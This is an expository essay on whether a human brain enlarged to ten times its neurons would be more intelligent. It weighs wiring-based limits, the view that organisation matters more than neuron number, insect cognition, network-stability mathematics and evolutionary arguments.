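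Folding shortens the brain's wiring by bringing distant parts of the cortex closer together. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 cm² of cortex. A human has about 2,000 cm², most of it hidden in folds. Shorter wiring may be a benefit of folding rather than its cause. *Cortical folding scales universally with surface area and thickness* found that the amount of folding depends on the cortex's area and thickness, not on its number of neurons. The same relation fits crumpled balls of paper, so physical forces acting on a growing sheet may largely explain the folds.

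### Hofman's peak

Hofman estimated the limit from the volumes of different parts of primate brains. In monkeys, apes and humans, the grey matter of the cortex grows as the 0.985 power of brain volume and the white matter as the 1.241 power. Doubling brain volume therefore multiplies the grey matter by 1.98 and the white matter by 2.36. The cerebellum, the brainstem and the other structures outside the cortex occupy the remaining space. This space grows with the brain at first, but eventually the white matter takes up so much of each increase in volume that the space starts to shrink. Hofman puts its maximum at 366 cm³, in a brain of 3,575 cm³. At about 8,750 cm³, the cortex would fill the entire brain.

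A reconstruction shows how the model works. Besides the exponents, it needs a constant for each kind of tissue, and two of Hofman's other figures supply them: his prediction of 1,470 cm³ of white matter in a 3,000 cm³ brain, and the point at 8,750 cm³ where the remaining space runs out. With all volumes in cubic centimetres, the remaining space S in a brain of volume V is:

S(V) = V − 0.419·V^0.985 − 0.0712·V^1.241

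| Brain volume (cm³) | Grey matter (cm³) | White matter (cm³) | Other structures (cm³) | Other structures (share of brain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (about human) | 530 | 570 | 300 | 22% |
| 2,800 | 1,040 | 1,350 | 410 | 15% |
| 3,580 | 1,330 | 1,830 | 420 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 1,840 | 2,770 | 380 | 8% |
| 8,750 | 3,200 | 5,550 | 0 | 0% |

The reconstruction peaks at about 3,580 cm³, almost exactly where Hofman puts the peak, although its construction did not guarantee that agreement. It does not match his model exactly, since its maximum remaining space is about 420 cm³ and his is 366 cm³. The curve is very flat near the top. A brain of 2,800 cm³ has 97% of the maximum and one of 5,000 cm³ has 91%, so even if the remaining space did measure ability, brains of very different sizes would perform about equally well.

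The position of the peak is too uncertain to justify a figure as precise as 3,575 cm³. Hofman gives the white-matter exponent an error of ±0.020. If the reconstruction's white-matter volume for a human-sized brain is held fixed, raising the exponent by 0.020 moves the peak to about 3,100 cm³, and lowering it by the same amount moves the peak to about 4,200 cm³. The peak also depends on the starting proportions. Elsewhere in the review, Hofman says that a human brain is about 50% cortical grey matter and 35% white matter, whereas the reconstruction gives 38% and 41%. Using his percentages with the same exponents puts the peak at about 2,800 cm³. The model is so sensitive because the remaining space is a small difference between large numbers. At the peak, a 5% error in the white matter changes the remaining space by more than a fifth.

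Other measurements of white matter could put the peak at a much larger brain size. Hofman has white matter rising from 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets to 35% in humans. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* has it rising from around a third of the cerebrum in smaller primates to 48% in humans. The percentages are not directly comparable, since the cerebrum excludes the cerebellum and brainstem. But the second rise is small for a 350-fold range of sizes, and implies an exponent of only about 1.06. With an exponent of 1.10, the reconstruction would peak at about 40 times the human brain volume. Since the peak could fall anywhere from twice the present size to 40 times, the model is little help in predicting how well a brain ten times larger would work.

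### Two other estimates

Hofman also describes an older hypothesis by Prothero and Sundsten, based on folding. Every fibre between a fold of the cortex and the rest of the brain has to pass through the base of the fold, which they call a window. As a brain grows, its cortex gains surface area, but the folds become more numerous and narrower. The total area of the windows increases until the brain reaches 2,800 cm³, then shrinks even though the cortex keeps growing, so more neurons have to communicate through less space. This would slow responses and reduce contact between the folds and the rest of the brain.

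This estimate is close to Hofman's, but both assume that larger brains would follow the anatomical trends seen in living mammals. The window would also matter less if each neuron in a fold sent fewer fibres through it. Large brains already have fewer long-distance connections per neuron, so a smaller window could still carry enough fibres.

Cochrane and colleagues begin with time instead of space. They treat the brain as a control system that has to compare each incoming signal with all of its memories, and they measure intelligence by how much memory it can compare in a given time. A brain with few links per memory element (they count each synapse as one) needs many steps to reach all of its memory, but it can be small. A brain with many links needs few steps, but its fibres make it huge. They assume 2 milliseconds per synapse and a signal speed of 10 metres per second, and compare three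 designs:

| Design | Links per element | Steps | Width of brain | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 101 ms |
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 20 ms |
| Fully connected | 10^15 | 1 | 100 m | 10 seconds |

The widths are rough. By their rule that volume rises in proportion to the number of fibres, the fully connected brain should be about 460 metres wide, not 100, which strengthens the case against full connection. The best design is one where signals spend about as long travelling as they spend at synapses, and by these figures the human brain is close to it.

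They then vary the number of links and the speed of the axons together. The optimum is a brain of about twice the present volume. By their measure, the human brain performs 20 to 30% below this optimum, so doubling its volume would improve performance by 25 to 43%, a small gain for twice the tissue. The performance curve has a broad plateau around the optimum, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact values they chose.

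Their calculation for thicker axons contains an error. They say an axon must be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast, which would give it 16 times the volume, but they then assume only four times the volume. On that assumption, the brain becomes 1.6 times as wide and handles information about 25% faster. With 16 times the volume, it would be 2.5 times as wide, and the longer distances would more than cancel the faster signals. The fourfold figure is roughly right for axons with myelin, however, so their result may be reasonable despite the error. They also assume that white matter fills about 90% of the brain, far more than Hofman measured.

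The definition of intelligence matters more than any of these numbers. Long distances would badly slow a brain that had to consult every memory before acting, but people don't seem to think like that. Someone can recognise a friend's face without checking it against everything they know about tax law. If a signal only has to reach the relevant modules, a larger brain can store more and still answer quickly, as long as those modules are near one another. Cochrane and colleagues deliberately leave out how cleverly the brain chooses what to compare, so their model can show the delay from searching an entire larger brain without establishing that such a search would be necessary.

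### From leftover space to ability

In Hofman's model, the volume of the structures outside the cortex peaks and then declines as brains get larger. He treats this volume as a measure of processing power, and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum. He reasons that a very large primate brain might be less able to integrate the work of its neurons, even though its cortex had more of them. The structures outside the cortex relay signals to it and work closely with it, so a cortex with too little support from them could well perform badly. But nobody has measured how much support the cortex needs, and Hofman doesn't calculate performance from the amount of support.

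Comparing living primates can't settle the matter, because their cortex and other brain structures grow together. A human has more of both than a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee has more of both than a monkey. The model therefore predicts the same ranking whether ability depends on the size of the cortex or of the other structures. The predictions differ only beyond about 3,500 cm³, and no primate has a brain that large. Elephants and the largest whales do, but their brains did not grow by the same rules as primate brains.

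The relative size of the supporting structures doesn't help the argument either. In the reconstruction, their share of brain volume falls from 39% in a 100 cm³ monkey brain to 22% in a human-sized brain and 12% at the peak. If a falling share harmed thinking, monkeys should have an advantage over us. Hofman's argument requires that absolute volume matters and share doesn't, at least until the peak, but he gives no reason for this.

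The model also conflicts with another pattern that Hofman reports. The cerebellum takes up about 10 to 15% of the brain's mass in different groups of mammals. At the model's peak, all the structures outside the cortex fill 366 cm³, only 10% of the brain. A cerebellum of the usual relative size would take all of that space or more, leaving none for the brainstem, which controls breathing. At least one of the two patterns would have to fail before the brain reached the peak, so the model can't describe a primate brain that grows while keeping all its present proportions.

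The reconstruction fails more plainly at ten times the neurons. For a brain of 20,000 cm³, roughly the size the primate rule predicts, it gives 114% of the volume to the cortex, so the fitted curves can't both hold at that size. This could mean that no primate brain will ever have that many neurons, or that white matter would grow more slowly in very large brains than in the ones researchers have measured, and the formula alone isn't enough to tell which.

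Hofman acknowledges that such extrapolations assume brains will keep developing as they did in the past, and that new structures or greater specialisation could appear. Within the existing body plan, though, he sees no series of small improvements that would take the human brain much further. Assuming an unchanged design is reasonable if the brain is only being enlarged, but growth rules have differed even among mammals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that white matter in rodents grows as the 2.009 power of the number of cortical neurons, so ten times the neurons would need about 100 times the white matter. The average axon also gets markedly thicker. A forecast based only on rodents would have made a cortex like ours seem unattainable, but primates evolved one because their brains grow differently. An engineer who could change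 the growth rules would have even less reason to accept Hofman's limit.

Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, told Scientific American that he doubts brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He thinks "a law of diminishing returns" is more likely, which would mean that brain function levels off instead of declining. Balasubramanian also expects diminishing returns from adding brain cells indefinitely.

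The evidence on wiring supports Laughlin's claim better than Hofman's. As a brain grows, more of each addition goes into fibres and the average signal has further to travel, so each new neuron would plausibly contribute less. Ability would fall only if the new neurons did more harm than good, which could happen if they lengthened the routes between the old ones and added little of their own. But a brain can limit the damage by keeping the old modules compact and connecting the new ones through a few long fibres. A useless addition would then mainly waste space and energy. None of the three models calculates how much a new module would contribute to solving a problem, and without that figure no one can say whether ability peaks, or where.

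## The view that organisation matters more than number

How much a new module adds depends on what it does and what it connects to. Some biologists think these two factors explain far more about intelligence than the number of neurons does. The best-known case for this view is *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), in which the insect researchers Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue that cognitive ability may depend less on brain size than people generally assume.

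### What small brains can do

According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, roughly one for every 100,000 in a human brain. More than half of the bee's neurons process input from the eyes. Yet a bee learns its way around the landscape and tells its nestmates where to find food by dancing. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) lists harder tasks that bees have learned in experiments: looking for food after passing a certain number of landmarks, choosing whichever of two images they have not seen before, and telling whether one shape is above or below another.

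Neuron count is also a poor guide to which insects do the most. A cockroach has about 1.2 million neurons, nearly 50% more than a worker honeybee. Male honeybees also have more than workers, about 1.15 million, but they don't forage, and their extra neurons may mostly serve their larger eyes. The smallest insects fly, mate and search for hosts with brains of 10,000 cells or fewer.

Some of these abilities need very little circuitry. *Counting insects* describes a model with 530 units that estimates how many items are in an image, up to about five. The model reliably tells two from three but is barely better than chance at telling three from four, much like a human infant. An extra 500 neurons would be a very small addition even to a fruit fly's brain.

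Vasas and Chittka built a model that counts with only four units. Bees inspect a pattern by flying over its items one at a time from a centimetre or two away, and the model relies on this. The first unit responds whenever the view changes between light and dark. It feeds two memory units, whose activity fades over a few seconds. One is nearly at its maximum after any recent change, while the other rises a little with each change, keeping a rough tally. The last unit subtracts the tally from the other memory, so its output falls as the bee passes more items. A bee looking for two items instead of four can land if the output is still high when it finishes the scan, and leave if it drops too low. The model reproduced the choices of real bees and was better than them at recognising that a blank sheet has fewer items than a sheet with two. A real brain would probably need tens of neurons for this,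 because neurons are noisy.

This result supports the case for organisation, since a good flight path greatly reduces the number of neurons needed. But if four units can count to four, the task is easy, and a bee's success at it is weak evidence of how many neurons harder thinking needs. Vasas and Chittka doubt that bees need any concept of number to pass these tests. They predict that bees could not learn to pick the middle one of three numbers, because the circuit in their model judges each pattern separately.

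Brain size also seems to matter somewhat among bees. Collado, Montaner and colleagues (2021), in *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, caught 120 wild bees of 16 species and gave each one seven chances to learn whether a yellow or a blue strip carried sugar. They then dipped both strips in water to see which one the bee would try first. Species with heavier brains chose the right colour more often. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with the top of the estimated range more than seven times the bottom. They also report an effect of brain size relative to body size, but that range includes zero. They weighed the brains but did not count neurons, so the result can't separate the effect of brain weight from that of neuron number.

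### More copies of the same circuit

Chittka and Niven think body size partly explains why some animals have large brains even though small brains can do so much. Large animals have more muscle to control and need larger neurons to send signals over longer distances. Larger brains also contain more copies of the same circuits. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka describes "an endless repetition of the same neural circuits" and compares many large brains to bigger hard drives.

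Extra copies of a circuit do help. If ten circuits make the same estimate and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the typical error to about a third. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred circuits. If each circuit instead handles one small patch of an image, ten times the circuits can cover the image with patches about a third as wide. Chittka and Niven accept that repetition improves precision and detail, allows more parallel processing and increases storage, but they think these advantages are unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour.

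However, more storage can produce new kinds of behaviour. The animal in the earlier example, which can keep track of only two steps, might gain a third just by having more copies of the circuits that hold steps in memory. Chittka and Niven's argument is more convincing for eyesight than for memory, because an extra copy of a visual circuit mostly sharpens the picture.

Larger brains also have more distinct areas in the cortex, which looks like something more than repetition. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, puts numbers on his argument that these areas are a way of coping with size. He compares mammals from mice to whales and finds that the number of neurons rises roughly as the 2/3 power of grey matter volume. The number of synapses per neuron and the number of areas both rise as the 1/3 power. For a cortex with 100 times the neurons, that means:

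| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Grey matter volume | 1,000 times |
| Cortical areas | 10 times |
| Neurons per area | 10 times |
| Synapses per neuron | 10 times |
| Share of all cortical neurons that one neuron contacts | one tenth |

The number of synapses per neuron grows in proportion to the number of neurons per area, so a neuron can still contact the same share of its own area. In a cortex with 100 times as many neurons, both numbers grow tenfold, because the number of areas also grows tenfold. If the number of areas had stayed the same, each area would have 100 times as many neurons, and a neuron could contact only a tenth as large a share of them.

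The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the brain with 860 billion neurons. If it weighed 13.5 times as much as ours, as the primate rule predicts, each neuron would have about 1.35 times as many synapses. The brain would then need more than seven times as many areas as ours to keep each one as well connected.

Changizi's argument is a good reason not to measure intelligence by counting brain areas, but a weaker reason to think that extra areas add nothing, because an area that exists to save wiring can still take on a new job. Scientific American gives a more direct reason for doubt: a cow's brain is over 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. That is a common impression, though it would be hard to design a test that is fair to both animals.

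### Is the cortex a general computer?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think it is a mistake to look for any single measure such as the number of neurons. They argue that thinking is inseparable from sensing and moving, so animals with very different bodies think in different ways. Rating brains by their number of neurons would make sense if the cortex worked like a general-purpose computer, processing information from the senses and leaving the muscles to carry out the result, but they reject that idea.

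Some of the evidence comes from vision. The primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of seeing, is about half as large in macaque monkeys as in humans. Later visual areas are only 14% as large, so they account for much more of the difference between the species. But these later areas also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is unclear how much of the growth was for seeing and how much was for thinking. Barton and Barrett suspect that the question makes no sense.

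They also describe experiments in which the body affects performance on tasks that seem purely mental. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species and found that each species' responses depended on how opposable its thumbs were. In a test for babies, an adult hides a toy in a new place after the baby has repeatedly found it in an old one. Many babies keep reaching for the old place, but some of them reach for the new one if the experimenter stands them up or attaches weights to their arms. This suggests that the test doesn't only measure whether they have a stable idea of the toy.

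Barton and Barrett compare the search for the best measure of brain power to an argument over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders is the better measure of its design. Both may correlate with faster acceleration, but neither explains how engines work or why they differ. The problem is harder for brains because brain power, unlike acceleration, can't be measured directly.

Differences in organisation are a strong objection to ranking very different animals on one scale. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring, so it is hard to say which of its neurons to compare with a crow's. However, Gerhard Roth, whose theory combines neuron number with speed, told Scientific American that bees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision, navigation and memory. Even if he is right,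 similar circuits for particular tasks don't make intelligence a single quantity.

The objection is weaker against an enlarged human brain, because its owner would have the same senses and hands as other people and could take the same tests. On Barton and Barrett's view, though, it is unclear what the extra neurons would work on, since the eyes would send no more information than before. The neurons could still help if they let the person do more with that information, as a chess master does more than a beginner with the same view of the board.

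### The cerebellum's part in thought

Theories that count only cortical neurons leave out most of the neurons in a human brain. Barton and Barrett argue that there is little basis for excluding them, because behaviour depends on networks that connect the cortex to other structures. In most mammals the cortex and cerebellum have expanded together, but on several branches of the ape family the cerebellum expanded rapidly relative to the cortex. That expansion would be surprising if ape intelligence came only from a larger cortex.

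Growth alone can't show what the cerebellum was doing, since apes also needed good control of their limbs. Saban and Gabay (2023), in *Contributions of Lower Structures to Higher Cognition*, explain why there is little direct evidence. Electrodes on the scalp mainly pick up activity in the cortex, and brain scanners detect activity poorly in small structures below it. Researchers who expect to find thinking in the cortex also tend to choose scanner settings that cover the cerebellum badly. Clinicians pay more attention to problems with movement than with thinking in patients whose cerebellum is damaged.

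Better methods have shown that structures below the cortex are involved in tasks once credited to the cortex. Saban and Gabay describe an experiment by Collins and colleagues that controlled which eye saw each image. Signals from the two eyes stay largely separate until they reach the cortex, so a benefit from showing both images to the same eye suggests that earlier structures are involved. Collins and colleagues found this benefit when people compared clusters of dots, but not when they compared written numerals. The result supports the view that thinking involves more than the cortex, but it does not show what the cerebellum does, because the experiment concerns structures below the cortex in general.

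The cerebellum is a problem for any theory based on a simple count of neurons. If cerebellar neurons counted as much as cortical ones, elephants should be more intelligent than humans, because they have more neurons in total. Yet the cerebellum probably has some part in thought, so its neurons must count for something. This suggests that a neuron's value depends on where it is and what it connects to, as people who stress organisation have argued. Enlarging the cortex but not the cerebellum might therefore bring less benefit than the number of new cortical neurons would suggest.

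### Better neurons and better networks

Human neurons seem broadly similar to those of other large-brained mammals, which weakens the idea that human intelligence depends on unusual neurons. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, compares cortical neurons across mammals. Humans and most other large-brained species have longer dendrites, the branches that receive signals, than small-brained species do. Their dendrites also have more spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form. The types of neuron, their electrical behaviour and the way they form circuits are very similar across mammals. Even the human frontal cortex, often associated with planning and reasoning, seems to be no larger than expected for a great ape with a brain our size.

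These similarities make it unlikely that human intelligence comes from a wholly new kind of brain tissue. Longer dendrites could still matter, since they allow a neuron to combine more inputs. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova et al., 2018) reports that, in tissue surgeons had removed from patients' brains, patients with higher IQs tended to have neurons with larger dendrites and faster electrical pulses. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences in intelligence* (Genç et al., 2018) reports that, in brain scans of healthy people, those with higher intelligence test scores tended to have sparser dendrites in the cortex.

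The results seem to conflict but could both be right, because one study measured individual cells from a small part of the brain, while the other estimated how densely branches fill the cortex as a whole. A cortex could have large neurons and still have sparse branches overall. Neither study can show whether the dendrites made people more intelligent, and surgical patients may differ from other people in ways that affect both their neurons and their scores.

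The evidence on networks is weaker than it first appeared. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with shorter paths between brain areas have higher IQs, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow. In such studies, two areas count as linked if their activity rises and falls together, and these links need not match the brain's actual fibres. Kruschwitz and colleagues (2018) looked for the same relationship in a much larger group and did not find it. Efficient wiring may still be important for intelligence, but path length measured this way does not seem to explain why some people score higher than others.

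### The part that culture plays

Some of what makes people capable is outside the brain. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, point out that nobody starting from scratch could work out how to split the atom in one lifetime, or even think of trying. People can do such things because they inherit language, tools and knowledge, and others teach them.

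Bridges and colleagues tested whether an insect could learn something from another that it could not discover alone. They built a box with sugar solution under a lid. To open it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours without a trained bee to copy, and none opened a box. The experimenters could train bees to do it only by placing a temporary reward under the blue tab, which took about two days. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13 hours, and five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

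A bee's abilities can therefore depend on its companions as well as its neurons. But the experiment also shows the limits of culture, since two-thirds of the bees failed to learn a two-step task and the knowledge originally came from human trainers. Nothing suggests that bees could build on it for generations as people do. Larger brains may help people do this, but humans and bees differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

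Fossils provide another reason not to judge ability by brain size alone. *Homo floresiensis*, a small relative of modern humans, had a brain of about 430 cm³, less than a third of the size of ours. Mahon notes that it made sophisticated tools and may have travelled by boat. We can't tell from the tools how much each individual worked out alone and how much it learned from others.

A person with the 860-billion-neuron brain might do worse than an ordinary educated adult on most tests if they grew up without language or teaching. A fair comparison would give both people the same upbringing, so that cultural knowledge could not explain any difference between them.

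The benefits of extra neurons might also take time to appear, because people with larger brains could invent new concepts and ways of teaching that their children would then build on. But cooperation already gives us some of what a larger brain would provide. Ten people can divide a search or a long calculation among themselves. A larger brain would have the clearest advantage with ideas that require one person to see how all the parts fit together, since these are harder to divide among a group.

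### When organisation would prevent gains

Organisation can make extra neurons useful, so number and organisation are not really rival explanations. The compact growth of primate brains and the division of the cortex into areas are both kinds of organisation. Without such arrangements, many of the new neurons might contribute very little. But good organisation can't replace neurons entirely. A bee's 810,000 neurons probably couldn't store everything a person knows, however well they were arranged.

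Most versions of the view therefore imply that adding neurons helps only under certain conditions. Changizi's argument implies that a larger cortex needs to divide into more areas if its neurons are to stay well connected. If the cerebellum helps with thought, it may have to grow too. The cultural argument implies that a person with a larger brain would still need teaching, and Barton and Barrett's implies that the gains will depend on the task and on the body. In principle, an engineer or further evolution could meet all of these conditions.

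Chittka and Niven come closer to denying that the gains would be important. If extra neurons mostly repeat existing circuits, the brain with 860 billion neurons might see finer detail, remember more and make fewer mistakes. It could beat the best people at things they already do, but it would be unlikely to do anything wholly new. Denying even these smaller gains would require showing that existing circuits already work so well that more copies wouldn't help, and the evidence from insects doesn't show that.

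Cockroaches, male honeybees and cows show that a brain can have more neurons without being noticeably more intelligent. But evolution may have added those neurons to run a larger body or larger eyes. These examples are therefore good evidence against the idea that an extra neuron adds intelligence wherever it goes, but much weaker evidence about neurons added to the circuits people use for memory and reasoning.

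## The view that an enlarged brain would malfunction

One view is that a brain enlarged without retuning would grow wrongly or lose control of its own activity. Retuning means adjusting whatever has to match the number of neurons, such as the strength of synapses, the mix of cell types and the timing of growth. On this view, a person with an untuned brain of 860 billion neurons might have seizures or severe mental illness, or be unable to think coherently at all. This is more pessimistic than the objections from wiring and organisation, under which extra neurons would still form working circuits.

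### Did evolution make brains adjustable?

In an online exchange about emulated brains, which are computer copies of biological ones, one commenter expected that anyone who could build a brain could soon build a bigger and better one. The commenter argued that enlarging a brain is the easier step, because going from an ape's brain to ours mostly took changes to a few settings that control growth. About 2.9 billion years passed between the first life and the first brains, but our lineage tripled its brain size in at most 7 million years. The commenter added that children and people with dwarfism or gigantism show that human brains can work at different sizes.

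The other commenter replied that a bigger brain would be easy to make but not necessarily better. More processors make a program finish sooner but don't improve its answers. Some programs do give better answers when a particular number is increased, such as the number of steps in an approximation, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be in a worm's brain. Our ancestors' brains also grew over millions of years in which individuals with faulty brains left fewer descendants. Injury and hunger were common, so selection favoured brains that still worked when their growth was stunted. The commenter doubted that any similar pressure had prepared brains to work when they grew unusually large.

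The comparison of evolutionary times is weak evidence that brains are easy to enlarge, because it can't separate growth from the other changes that selection made over the same period. Variation among living people is better evidence. Some healthy adults have more than twice as many cortical neurons as others, so human development can produce working brains across that range, but a tenfold increase is far outside it.

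### Three ways to add neurons

The sceptical commenter also asked what "bigger" meant, and whether it meant replacing each neuron with two and connecting them in the same way. The likely faults depend on how the brain is enlarged.

Suppose an engineer replaces each neuron with ten copies and links every copy to all ten copies of each neuron that the original contacted. The copies fire together, so each neuron receives ten times as much input through ten times as many connections, and the brain would be overexcited. If the engineer weakens every synapse to a tenth of its old strength, the ten copies do what the single neuron did, with less random noise. If the engineer instead links each copy only to others in its own set, the result is ten separate brains, which would still have to share the single stream of decisions that Wolfram describes.

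The engineer could also extend the cortical sheet by adding patches with the same thickness and local wiring. Each neuron would keep roughly its old number of inputs, but the eyes and ears would send no more signals than before. Those signals would have to spread over ten times the area, or most of the new cortex would have to get its input from other cortex. Something similar may have happened in human evolution. *Keeping the balance* (Duński and Pękowska, 2022) describes the tethering hypothesis, which is that the rapid expansion of the human cortex disrupted the old pattern of connections and allowed new networks to form. If that is right, the disruption helped make human thought possible, though selection had many generations to remove arrangements that failed.

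Finally, the engineer could prolong growth. In the developing cortex, cells called radial glia can multiply before they start producing neurons. Each extra round of division doubles their number, so ten times the neurons would take three to four extra rounds. Duński and Pękowska report that human radial glia renew themselves more readily than those of other primates. Genes called *NOTCH2NL*, which chimpanzees and gorillas have only in a non-working form, may be part of the reason. In mice and in organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), these genes made radial glia divide more and delayed their change into neurons.

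Prolonging growth needs the fewest instructions but gives the least control over the result. The cortex produces the neurons of its deep layers before those of its upper layers, so the kind of neuron added would depend on when the extra cell divisions happened. The new neurons would also have to form connections over longer distances using the existing rules for wiring.

### When a large network becomes unstable

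In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, published a result that seems to support the malfunction view. He studied a network of N units, which could be species in an ecosystem or neurons in a brain. Each unit returns to its resting level after a disturbance if the others leave it alone, and the rate of return is the damping. A fraction C of the possible links exist. Their strengths are random, positive as often as negative, with a typical size of σ. With the damping set to 1, as the ecologist Stefano Allesina explains, a large network of this kind is almost certainly stable if

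σ√(NC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(NC) is greater than 1.

Each unit has about NC inputs. Some push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel and typically total σ√(NC) rather than σNC. A disturbance dies out if this total is weaker than the damping, but grows as the units pass it around if the total is stronger.

In a network of 1,000 units with a 10% chance of a link between any two, each unit has about 100 inputs, so the typical link strength, σ, must be below 0.1 for the network to be stable. If the network grows to 10,000 units and the chance of a link stays at 10%, each unit has about 1,000 inputs and σ must be below 0.032, which is about 3.2 (√10) times weaker. A network that grew but kept its old link strengths could therefore become unstable even if every unit was healthy.

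But C would not stay fixed as a real brain grew, because keeping it fixed would require far too much room for wiring. If each unit in the larger network still has 100 inputs, C falls to 1%. NC is then the same as before, so the limit on σ does not change and the argument fails.

Living brains fall between these two cases. If a given volume of brain always contains about the same number of synapses, as the limited evidence suggests, the number of inputs per neuron rises with the mass per neuron. The scaling rules described earlier then show how much weaker the links would have to be after a tenfold increase:

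| How the brain grows | Inputs per neuron | Highest safe link strength, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of inputs per neuron | unchanged | 100% |
| Primate rule | 1.35 times | 86% |
| Rodent rule | 3.5 times | 53% |
| Same chance of a link | 10 times | 32% |
| Exact copies of every neuron | 10 times | 10% |

Exact copies need the largest correction because their signals rise and fall together and so don't cancel. A brain that grew by the primate rule would need synapses only 14% weaker, and might need no change if it began well below the limit.

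May also gave an example in which dividing a network into blocks made it more stable. A network of 12 units with 15% of the possible links was almost never stable, but three separate blocks of four units, with 45% of the possible links inside each, were stable 35% of the time. May's formula for large networks gives both arrangements the same stability limit, because each unit has the same average number of links in both. The advantage therefore probably comes from the blocks being tiny, and it may not extend to modules in the human cortex, which contain far more than four neurons.

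Living networks also differ from random ones in more important ways. Allesina points out that May's result is hard to reconcile with the huge variety of species that live together in nature. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) found that stability depends heavily on whether linked species help or harm each other. Pairs in which one species benefits and the other loses, such as predator and prey, help to stabilise a network, while pairs that help each other or harm each other make it less stable. If predators and prey are tightly coupled, a network of any size and complexity can be stable. The same mathematics applies to any system of differential equations, so it could apply to neurons, but brains have their own patterns of links that an ecological model doesn't include.

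Even a brain past May's limit would not necessarily malfunction. The formula only describes what happens to small disturbances near a resting state, and a working brain is never at rest. A neuron also has a maximum firing rate, so its activity can't grow without end. The network might have seizures, but it might also settle into irregular activity that could still be useful.

### Balancing excitation and inhibition

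An excitatory neuron paired with an inhibitory one is the closest thing in the brain to a predator and its prey. Excitatory neurons make their targets more likely to fire, while inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. If an excitatory neuron drives an inhibitory one that connects back to it, any rise in the excitatory neuron's activity causes the inhibitory neuron to reduce it. When this control fails, activity can spread from neuron to neuron and cause a seizure.

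The balance between excitation and inhibition becomes more important as the number of inputs rises. If a neuron receives 1,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory pulses in some period, all equally strong and arriving at random, the average net effect is zero, with chance fluctuations of about 45 pulses either way. With ten times as many of each, the fluctuations grow only 3.2 times, to about 141 pulses. But if inhibition is 10% too weak, the excess excitation grows tenfold, from 100 pulses to 1,000. A small imbalance that the original brain could tolerate might therefore overwhelm an enlarged one whose neurons had many more inputs.

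*Neurogenic Effects of Inorganic Arsenic and Cdk5 Knockdown in Zebrafish Embryos* cites reports of too few inhibitory neurons in autism, early brain overgrowth in autistic boys, and autism-like behaviour in mice with extra upper-layer neurons. These reports are a good reason to add excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the right proportions when enlarging a brain.

Brains also do much of their own retuning. A neuron can weaken its excitatory synapses if it stays too active for too long, and strengthen them if it stays too quiet. The 14% correction under the primate rule looks small enough for these adjustments to make. Nobody knows whether they could make the tenfold correction needed after copying every neuron, especially if seizures began before the synapses had time to adjust.

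### Why evolution didn't go further

If larger brains would be better, why don't we already have them? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this kind of question the evolutionary optimality challenge and ask it of any proposal to improve the human body. Natural selection has tested human bodies for much longer than any engineer could, so if a simple improvement never spread, it may have a hidden drawback. For larger brains, that drawback could be malfunction.

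Bostrom and Sandberg allow three classes of exception:

- **Changed trade-offs:** something that did more harm than good for hunter-gatherers may be worthwhile now.
- **Value discordance:** people may want things that don't help them leave more descendants.
- **Evolutionary restrictions:** an improvement may have been out of selection's reach, or there may not have been enough time for it to spread.

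The best explanation for why humans did not evolve larger brains is that larger brains had disadvantages that matter less today. Food was often scarce during human evolution, and a newborn's brain uses about 60% of the baby's energy. A larger head would also have made birth more dangerous. Babies could have avoided some of these problems by growing more after birth, but a longer period of immaturity was far riskier then than it is now. Many people today have plenty of food, access to caesarean sections and a safe childhood. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, therefore give a "green light" to moderately more brain growth before birth, or slightly longer growth in infancy.

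A newborn's brain weighs roughly 0.4 kg, so one 13.5 times as heavy would weigh over 5 kg, more than most whole babies. Even a caesarean section could not solve the problem of its size. Nearly all the extra growth would have to happen after birth or outside a human body, and ordinary medicine provides no experience with either.

Value discordance could also explain why selection stopped. Someone might value a brain that was good at abstract mathematics even if that ability had never helped anyone find food or raise children. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn against using this explanation too freely. If greater mathematical ability would have spread unless it reduced the number of descendants, we should be able to suggest how it reduced them. If we can't, the ability may have a harmful effect that we have overlooked.

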